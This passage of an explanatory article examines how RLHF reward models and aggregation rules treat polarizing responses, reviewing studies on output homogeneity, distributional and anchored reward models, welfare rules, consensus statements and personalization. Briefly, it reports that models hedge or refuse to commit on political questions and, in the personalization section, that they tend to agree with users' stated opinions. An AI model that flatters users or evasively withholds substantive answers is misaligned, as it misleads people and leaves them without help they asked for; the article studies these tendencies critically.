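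Whether those numbers are high depends on how similar one would expect responses from varied writers to be. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues found that responses to unrelated requests usually had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that, because they share a topic and usually a format.

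They proposed a stricter baseline, using pairs of responses that answer the same request with different ideas. For example, one metaphor might compare time to a river and the other to a thief. They identified these pairs by grouping the responses' numerical representations and, separately, by having a language model label the ideas. The median similarity was 0.72 with the first method and 0.70 with the second, compared with 0.11 for responses to unrelated requests. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs exceeded 0.8, so passing that threshold doesn't show that two responses express the same idea.

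Some of the effect remains. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of pairs of responses to the same request had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. This baseline may also be too strict, because language models wrote the text in it. If they all share a house style, that style makes the different-idea pairs more similar too.

The two papers also disagree about the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 of the original responses, from 43 of the models, and found a river in 90% and weaving in 3%. In new responses from 15 more recent models, a river appeared in 81% and a weaver in 14%. Both sets contained many other comparisons. In each, a thief or pickpocket was slightly more common than a weaver.

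The two-cluster description was wrong, but the correction hardly makes the models look more original, because one idea dominated even more than that description implied. However, time was among the least diverse of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the example exaggerates how uniform the models usually are. A later version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes two "visually prominent regions" on a plot instead of two clusters, and says that the comparison with unrelated requests is only a guide to the scale.

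Neither team has human answers to the same requests, which would be the most useful comparison. The river is a very old metaphor, so people might choose it nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but left the submissions out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Even with a human baseline, these results couldn't show what effect the reward had, because Jiang and colleagues compared finished models without including their earlier versions. They leave open whether the similarity comes from the original training text, alignment or synthetic data. They also measured similarity, which doesn't establish blandness, since a writer can use the same river metaphor in a fresh or stale way.

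### Can users simply ask for more variety?

Prompting can recover some of the variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative wordings of the metaphor request on 15 models and 12 topics. One asked for an original metaphor that avoids clichés, and another told the model to work out what most language models would write and then choose something else. All five raised measured diversity in most comparisons.

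The most effective wording described the model as "a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery". On a measure of how many independent ways the responses differ, the score for all the models together rose from 44 to 120, and the average for a single model rose from 17 to 29. This wording also produced the shortest responses, so longer responses don't explain the gain.

The number of different ideas per topic rose only slightly, from the equivalent of 3.3 equally common ideas to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify, but the share it couldn't classify roughly doubled. Nobody checked whether the new metaphors were any good.

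Jang and colleagues tried several prompts to correct GPT-4o's lopsided answers, including one that told it about its bias, but the average error stayed above 0.4. When they asked for a list of answers at once, the error fell to 0.03. The earlier instruction to write four responses with different values probably works for a similar reason, since a model can vary its answers more easily when it writes them together than when it writes each one separately.

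Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't fix the loss of diversity just by changing how they use a finished model. But they tested only one such change, which was to stop the Think models from reasoning before they answered. That lowered accuracy on most tasks without restoring diversity. This result doesn't rule out gains from a better prompt.

If a model can still write unusual responses when asked, it has kept the ability and training has changed its default. Most users will see only the default. Getting unusual responses by asking for them doesn't show which stage of training set that default.

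### Models that are neutral on purpose

Developers can also make a model neutral deliberately, without any human votes. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this by rewarding political balance, but they had to add a second reward to stop the model from hedging.

They were concerned that models treat political subjects unevenly. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity on request but declined to write "a blanket attack" on Islam, offering a narrower critique instead. They built pairs of requests about matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and scored models on two measures. Sentiment consistency is high when a model's framing and tone are similar for both subjects, and helpfulness consistency is high when it gives direct, substantive answers to both.

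A model can score well on either measure and still be unhelpful. Hedging on everything keeps its tone perfectly even, and arguing for whatever each request suggests makes it direct with everyone but slanted in every answer. Phan and colleagues report that training only for sentiment consistency pushes a model towards hedging, refusals and presenting both sides without an answer, while training only for helpfulness pushes it towards uncritical advocacy.

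They therefore trained on both kinds of request. For the requests that tested balance, they multiplied two scores:

$$\text{reward}=r_{\text{balance}}\times r_{\text{substance}}$$

If both scores run from 0 to 1, a perfectly balanced answer with almost no content might get 1 for balance and 0.1 for substance. Multiplying the scores gives a reward of 0.1, whereas averaging them would give 0.55, so multiplication removes most of the benefit of being balanced without saying much.

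They trained Qwen3-14B this way on about a thousand prompts. Its sentiment consistency rose from 21% to 62% and its helpfulness consistency from 52% to 95%, both higher than the scores of any leading model they tested. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 38% and 76%. Language models did all the judging, but the one that judged the final results was not the one that supplied the rewards.

Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to measuring blandness, because its helpfulness score falls when a model hedges or refuses to commit. It also shows that reinforcement learning can make a model more neutral or more direct, depending on what is rewarded. A released chatbot may decline to take sides on abortion because its developers rewarded balance or wrote guidelines that call for it, so its neutrality alone is not evidence that pooled votes penalized polarizing answers.

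Researchers could test pooling separately by training several copies of a model from the same supervised version and changing only the reward. The first copy would use a reward fitted to pooled votes, and the second would use average ratings from the same people on the same responses. A third could use votes only on pairs where raters agreed, to show how much variety optimization removes when there is little disagreement to average away. They would need to train all the copies equally hard, leave out any reward for balance, and ask readers to judge neutrality, vagueness and typicality separately from similarity. If pooling makes models bland by ranking polarizing responses too low, the first copy should be more neutral than the second on subjects that divide people, and about equally neutral on other subjects.

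## Which training methods treat polarizing responses differently?

Developers who want to treat polarizing responses differently need a reward model that detects when a response divides people, and a rule for how to rank that response. Better detection doesn't settle which rule to use. Some rules rank a polarizing response higher than ordinary pooling does, and others are designed to rank it lower.

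### Reward models that predict a spread

A distributional reward model predicts a spread of scores for each response instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two versions. The categorical version divides probability among a fixed set of possible scores. The mean-and-variance version assumes that a response's utilities follow a bell curve across raters, and predicts the curve's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the utilities of responses A and B are independent, the chance that a rater prefers A is

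$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability, so $\Phi(0)$ is 50% and $\Phi(1)$ is 84%. The loss for each vote is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice.

The votes don't record a response's spread, $\sigma$, so the model has to estimate it from win rates. If two responses have the same mean but spreads of 1 and 3, the first wins 76% of votes and the second 62% against an opponent with a spread of 1 and a mean one point lower. If the opponent's mean is three points lower instead, they win 98% and 83%. A wide spread pulls win rates towards 50%, so a response that loses many votes even to poor opponents probably divides people.

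This loss ignores ties and treats slight and strong preferences alike. Zhang and colleagues, who studied contested pairs, changed it to use ties and preference strength. Their version assumes that a rater calls a tie if the two utilities differ by less than 0.5, reports a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and reports a strong one if they differ by more. Training fits the predicted share of each answer to the raters' actual answers. If two responses have equal means and the difference between their utilities has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no strong preferences. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts 13% ties and 62% strong preferences. Under the original loss, the predicted vote is 50:50 in both cases.

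They also allowed for correlated ratings, because a guest who loves one roast will probably love a similar one. During training, the variance of the difference becomes $\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B$, where the correlation $\rho$ rises with the share of raters who called the pair a tie. If both roasts have a spread of 2 and $\rho$ is 0.75, the difference between them has a spread of 1.4, compared with 2.8 if the ratings were uncorrelated. Two roasts can therefore both be polarizing even though raters hardly disagree about which is better.

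Zhang and colleagues flagged contested pairs by subtracting a multiple of the two spreads from the gap between the two means. A low result signals disagreement. The table compares how well the models detected strongly contested pairs and how often they predicted individual raters' choices.

| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
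| Bradley–Terry, two versions | 0.438 to 0.458 | 0.482 to 0.489 | 65% to 66% | 68% |
| Mean and variance, original loss | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53% | 57% |
| Mean and variance, revised loss | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66% | 68% |
| Predicted shares of each score from 1 to 5 | – | 0.648 | – | 66% |

The revised model beats the Bradley–Terry models at detection by far more than chance would explain, and it matches their accuracy. Its detection advantage over the original loss is less certain because only about 55 of the MultiPref test pairs were strongly contested, and the two perform almost equally on HelpSteer2. However, the original loss is much worse at predicting which response raters prefer.

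An AUROC of 0.615 is still modest, since random guessing scores 0.5. A detector this weak may be good enough to choose pairs for extra human ratings, but it is too unreliable to decide what to do with a single response. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could remove the flagged pairs or handle them specially during training. Removing them would take polarizing responses out of the data, as the filters described earlier do.

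### What binary votes leave out

Part of the difficulty is the data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of training methods, reports a result that pairwise votes aren't enough to identify how preferences are distributed in a mixed population, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses.

Populations with different preferences can produce the same pairwise results. For example, half the raters in one population might rank three responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, while in another population all six possible orders are equally common. Every pair splits 50:50 in both populations, even though in the first, B is everybody's second choice, and A and C are each ranked first by one half and last by the other. Asking each rater for a full ranking would reveal this difference, but not whether the raters who put A last loathe it or like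 it only a little less than B.

Raters may split evenly because their tastes differ, but they may also not care, or find the two responses impossible to compare and pick one only because the form requires it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that a better estimator can't tell these cases apart from anonymous binary votes alone, and studies two kinds of data that help. If developers ask the same person twice, firm raters repeat their answers, while raters who choose at random do so only half the time. Letting people abstain separates some of the remaining cases, and using both kinds of data separates more than either does alone.

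Dismissing careless raters may not solve the problem, because any cut-off would remove some real disagreement and keep some noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, relative to a random baseline for that person. Most people were more consistent than chance, but they differed by degree and did not fall into separate groups of good and bad raters.

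### Adding anchors

The mean-and-variance model has a further ambiguity, because a vote share determines only the ratio of the gap between the two means to their combined spread. A 60:40 vote fits a gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 just as well as a gap of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and spread by the same positive number leaves all predicted votes unchanged, as does adding the same constant to every mean.

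Their remedy is to label each response against two fixed thresholds, or anchors, such as "acceptable" and "good". Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the chances that the response's utility reaches the lower threshold $\tau_1$ and the higher threshold $\tau_2$, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the same chances converted into standard deviations. Then

$$\sigma=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+\sigma z_1$$

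Suppose the thresholds are 4 and 6. If 84% of raters put a response above 4 and 16% put it above 6, its mean is 5 and its spread is 1. If 60% put another response above 4 and 50% put it above 6, its mean is 6 and its spread is 7.9. The second response has a larger spread, which indicates that it divides people, because only 10% of raters place it between the thresholds, compared with 68% for the first.

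The method assumes that raters' valuations of a response follow a bell curve, but for the most polarizing responses they don't. If 60% of raters value a response at 10 and the rest value it at 0, the same 60% put it above both thresholds. The two $z$ values are then equal, so the formula divides by zero. A categorical model can represent two separate camps because, unlike a bell curve, it can have more than one peak.

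In tests with a small Llama model trained on MultiPref, adding anchors to the plain mean-and-variance model raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 73% to between 78% and 82%. But on another benchmark, one anchored model scored 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% of a Bradley–Terry model. Anchors also weakened the strong correlation between the predicted means and spreads.

These results don't show that the predicted spreads match human disagreement. Most preference datasets contain no anchor labels, so the labels came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek language models. The extra accuracy may come from using a stronger model to supply the labels, and a single automatic judge can't show how widely people differ. Human anchor labels could show this if several people rated whether each response was acceptable and whether it was good. Developers could then see which responses few raters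 considered acceptable but not good.

The ambiguity also matters little for ranking, because multiplying all means and spreads by ten, or adding a constant to the means, doesn't change which response has the highest mean or the highest value of $\mu-2\sigma$. It matters when developers compare spreads between separately trained models or read them as an amount of disagreement.

### Other reasons for a wide spread

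Even an accurate spread doesn't have to come from disagreement between people. It can come from a clash between objectives. Siththaranjan and colleagues summarize the share of variation that the responses themselves explain as

$$r^2=\frac{\text{variance of the mean scores}}{\text{variance of the mean scores}+\text{average variance within responses}}$$

The mean-and-variance model had an $r^2$ of 0.89 when trained on only the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF and 0.77 when trained on only the harmlessness comparisons. When trained on both, its $r^2$ fell to 0.53. The drop reflected the two standards behind the votes, even though the training data didn't label which standard each vote followed. A single rater who judged by both standards could have produced the same pattern.

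When developers do know the separate objectives, they can act on them directly. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, combine the standardized scores $Z_1,\dots,Z_M$ from several objectives with a soft minimum:

$$-\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{e^{-kZ_1}+\dots+e^{-kZ_M}}{M}$$

As $k$ approaches zero this becomes the plain average, and as $k$ grows it approaches the lowest score. A response that scores 3 for accuracy and −1 for format has the same average as one that scores 1 for both, but at $k=1$ the uneven response gets about −0.3 and the even one gets 1.

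On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the largest model trained this way averaged 0.254 over five runs, compared with 0.207 for a similar method that averages the objectives. Montero and colleagues warn that the soft minimum can amplify noise, because it concentrates on whichever objective scores lowest, even if that score is low because of a scoring error. The method encourages answers that meet every requirement, but it would discourage polarizing answers only if the separate scores came from different people.

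A reward model's scores can also be uncertain because it was trained on too little data. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models' scores for a correct account of who created Superman varied widely, and public controversy is very unlikely to explain that. Across chat prompts, the ten scores for a typical preferred response had a standard deviation of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 20. Part of this variation was a constant offset between models, and the gap between two responses' scores varied less.

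Banerjee and colleagues use such estimates to limit how far training moves towards responses with uncertain scores. In a simulation with three options, this cut the chance of ending up worse than the starting model from 39% to 0.15%. More training data should reduce this kind of uncertainty, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a distributional model would keep predicting a spread even with unlimited data. The two approaches can still have similar effects, because unusual responses are rare in the data and a cautious method might penalize them whether or not anyone dislikes them.

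### One example under different rules

Developers who know that a response divides people still have to choose a rule for combining those people's preferences. In the earlier five-rater example, that choice can change which response ranks highest. D is worth 10 to three raters and nothing to the other two, C is worth 5 to everyone, and W is worth 4 to everyone.

| Rule | D | C | W | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
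| Average utility | 6 | 5 | 4 | D |
| Nash learning (majority contests won) | 2 | 1 | 0 | D |
| Borda score | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | C |
| Nash welfare (geometric mean of utilities) | 0 | 5 | 4 | C |
| Worst-off rater | 0 | 5 | 4 | C |
| Low quantile (the value at the 10th percentile of raters) | 0 | 5 | 4 | C |

If each rater gets their favourite response, three get D and two get C, and average utility rises to 8, higher than any single response can achieve.

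Despite the shared name, Nash learning and Nash welfare are unrelated rules, and here they disagree. Nash welfare belongs to a family that Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used to combine people's predicted approval:

$$W_\alpha=\left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha}+\dots+u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

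The number $\alpha$ measures aversion to inequality. Setting it to 0 gives average utility, 1 gives Nash welfare (as a limit), and infinity gives the utility of the worst-off person. In the example, the choice switches from D to C once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.26, so even a mild aversion to inequality changes the choice.

That result depends on where the scale starts. If everyone's utility for every response rises by 10, D is worth 20 to three raters and 10 to two, while C is worth 15 to all five. The geometric mean is now 15.2 for D and 15 for C, so Nash welfare picks D. A developer who uses Nash welfare therefore has to decide what zero means, for instance that a response is no better than no response. Average utility and the worst-off rule rank the responses the same way wherever the scale starts.

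The quantile used in the low-quantile rule determines how large a minority must be to block a response. Two of the five raters dislike D, so its value is 0 at any quantile below 40% and 10 at any quantile above 40%. At the 1% quantile, slightly more than 1% of raters could block a response that everyone else loves.

With a bell curve, the rule can even penalize a response because one rater likes it much more than the others do. Suppose a response is worth 5 to four raters and 10 to the fifth. Everyone likes it at least as much as C, but its mean is 6 and its spread is 2, so the bell curve puts its 1% quantile at 1.3, well below C's 5. A categorical model that predicted the ratings correctly would put that quantile at 5, tying the response with C.

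### Penalizing disagreement on purpose

Siththaranjan and colleagues used a low quantile to make a reward model safer. They tested reward models on pairs of one harmful and one safe response, and counted how often each model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with raters about which response to an ordinary request was more helpful. All the models in the table were trained on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data.

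| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, scored by the 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored by the 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the low quantile cut the categorical model's rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without affecting helpfulness accuracy. The improvement over the standard model is smaller, because that model's rate was 25.1%, and accuracy is two points lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested which responses the reward models favoured, but they did not train a chatbot on the new scores.

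The rule worked because the harmful responses did well by one standard and badly by the other, which gave them a wide spread of scores. It would treat the wedding roast the same way, because a low quantile penalizes any response that some raters strongly oppose, whether for danger, politics or taste. Developers who want to penalize harmful responses but not harmless, divisive ones would have to limit the rule to prompts where harm is a real risk, or train a separate model for harmfulness, which requires knowing which standard each vote was based on.

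Fang and colleagues argue more broadly for caution. When they used their anchored models to choose the best of several responses, scoring by lower quantiles produced better choices. But they judged those choices with another reward model, which gives each response a single score. If that model also undervalues polarizing responses, avoiding them would look like an improvement.

### Statements written for group approval

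Bakker and colleagues made consensus an explicit goal rather than a by-product. They recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, sorted them into small groups, and asked each person to write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter language model generated 16 candidate statements from each group's opinions. A reward model then predicted how much each member would agree with each candidate, and the system selected the one with the highest average predicted agreement.

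The reward model's input included the opinion of the person whose agreement it was predicting, so that opinion was not hidden context. In tests where the researchers silently left out some members' opinions, those members' agreement was 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale, although they rated the statements' quality about the same.

Members were divided on about half of the questions, and on 41% of those, a statement won at least some agreement from every member. Members also preferred the best generated statement to the best opinion from another member 65% of the time, though those opinions had not been written to be acceptable to everyone. In a regression, fine-tuning raised agreement by 0.40 over prompting with examples, and then choosing statements by predicted approval added 0.12.

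Selecting for the worst-off member instead of the average made no reliable difference. One likely reason is that the model had learned to write conciliatory statements. If all 16 candidates resemble C, every rule will result in something like C. The choice of rule matters only when the candidates include something like D.

A consensus statement can be specific. The one on speed limits supported keeping the current limits but called for stricter enforcement near schools and more education about fuel use and pollution. It acknowledged the reasons given by the member who wanted lower limits but did not adopt that member's conclusion. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could misrepresent the minority by presenting such a statement as unanimous.

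### The case for consensus

The best argument for ranking polarizing responses lower applies when many people must share one answer. All the guests at a wedding hear the same toast, so the speaker can't give a roast only to the guests who would enjoy it. A group's travel plan or a policy statement is shared in the same way.

A response that all five raters must share still doesn't have to be the least objectionable one. Maximizing average utility still means choosing D. Whether that choice is fair depends on how much weight each person gets, and a polarizing response's score is far more sensitive to those weights than a consensus response's. If the two opponents' combined weight rises from 40% to 50%, D's score falls from 6 to 5, while C's stays at 5.

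Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, found that language model judges don't apply such weights consistently. They had judges score travel plans for groups of two to eight people, then reworded or reordered each plan without changing its content. For plans of medium and high quality, the variance in scores caused by these changes rose from 0.59 for two people to 1.10 for eight. When one judge assigned explicit weights, those also changed, most of all when some travellers were much more satisfied than others. Zheng and colleagues therefore estimate each person's satisfaction separately and fix the weights before seeing any plan. This makes the weighting consistent and open to inspection, but someone still has to choose the weights.

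The other argument for consensus is that it protects people from harm. A response that delights three people may seriously harm two, and an average lets the benefits outweigh the harm. But low ratings can also reflect mild irritation, and a rule that considers only the worst-off person gives someone who dislikes jokes as much power as someone who is harmed.

Such a rule doesn't always protect disadvantaged people either. In the college-admissions example, reading about the Pell Grant costs each well-off student one unit of utility and gives each low-income student ten. If utility measures only the effect of the response, the lowest utility is -1 when the chatbot mentions the grant and 0 when it doesn't, so the rule favors leaving the grant out. If utility measures a student's whole situation, say 100 for the well-off and 50 for the rest, mentioning the grant raises the lowest utility from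 50 to 60. Economists name the worst-off rule after the philosopher John Rawls, but he was concerned with people's overall position in society, which is much harder for a reward model to predict than their reaction to a paragraph.

### The case for personal answers

Personalization avoids much of this conflict when each user reads their own answer. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that pooled training serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on the pooled votes gives everyone direct answers. Gârbacea proposes that models learn each user's preferences from past conversations, explicit settings or small per-user additions to the model.

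The gain from personalization depends on how strongly people prefer their favourite response and how accurately the model identifies it. In the example, personal answers average 8, while giving everyone D, the best single response, averages 6. If D's supporters value it at 6 instead of 10, personal answers average 5.6, and giving everyone C averages 5. If D is worth 10 to its supporters and the model identifies each user's favourite with probability $a$, average utility is $3+5a$, so personalization beats giving everyone D only if the model is right more than 60% of the time.

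Offering varied responses is a simpler alternative, but users have to be able to choose between them. If the model wrote D for a random 60% of users and C for the rest, average utility would be 5.6, lower than if everyone got D. If it showed everyone both, each user could pick their favourite and the developer would need no profile, but everyone would have to read two answers.

Gârbacea responds to several objections to personalization:

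- Different behaviour for each user could make models harder to audit and hold to common standards. Gârbacea's answer is "bounded personalization", in which tone, length and technical level can vary but factual accuracy and safety rules can't. This is convincing for matters of style, and in Zhang and colleagues' data most disagreements involved style or ambiguous requests. It is less helpful for politics, where people also disagree about what counts as accurate or safe.
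- A model that knows a user's values and weaknesses could manipulate that user. Gârbacea replies that pooled models also influence people, by imposing majority norms on everyone. That is true, but a model that gives everyone the same answer can't tailor an appeal to one person's fears, so the two risks aren't equivalent. Letting users inspect and correct their profiles, as Gârbacea recommends, would reduce the risk without removing it.
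- Personal answers could trap users in filter bubbles, where they meet only views they already hold. Gârbacea accepts this danger and proposes that models also show users views they don't share. Models already tend to agree with opinions that users express, and a record of those opinions could make this easier.
- Separate models for billions of users would cost too much. Gârbacea points to systems that run thousands of small per-user additions on a single processor. New users remain a problem, because the model knows nothing about them yet.

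Pooling could also harm public debate. Gârbacea cites a study in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. The paper attributes this to aggregated training, but developers' guidelines or a reward for balance can also make a chatbot neutral. The finding therefore supports concern about uniform answers but is weaker evidence of their cause.

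### What raters' votes are for

Whether a polarizing response should rank lower also depends on why developers asked for votes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes several roles for raters, and a dissenting vote means something different in each.

| Role of raters | Meaning of a dissenting vote | How to combine votes |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the developers' own standards | Probably a mistake | A majority label is usually enough |
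| Give evidence about a fact | Probably a mistake, unless the rater has better information | A majority label can be justified |
| Give evidence about a community's views | Part of the answer | Keep the share of votes on each side |
| Decide on the public's behalf | A legitimate claim | Depends on what makes a decision fair |

Pooling ratings is defensible for questions of fact. If three independent raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. This gives no reason to override a minority on matters of taste, because if three in ten guests hate a roast, they aren't wrong about whether they enjoyed it.

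Coyne finds all these roles in existing projects, often mixed together. InstructGPT's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected labelers partly for agreement with those preferences. Anthropic let the raters for HH-RLHF decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Jury learning (2022) predicts each rater's judgment separately and makes the developer state which groups should decide, and in what proportions. Raters can't represent the public if the developer has removed those who disagree with its staff, so a project that claims both to screen raters this way and to represent the public misleads people about who is responsible for the result.

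Coyne recommends separate procedures for different questions. Raters could supply evidence about facts and about what a community finds offensive, while a representative group of the public could decide whether a model takes sides on political controversies. If the group chose neutrality, a polarizing political answer might then rank low because of that choice rather than because of the voting formula.

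Coyne and Gârbacea disagree about who should set the tone of a response. Coyne leaves it mainly to the company, which has its own interest in how its product sounds, whereas Gârbacea treats tone as the clearest case for letting each user decide. If a user asks for a roast as a wedding toast and the company prefers warmth, Coyne's argument permits the company's house style, while Gârbacea's supports the roast. Neither argument fully accounts for the wedding guests, who also have to listen to the toast.
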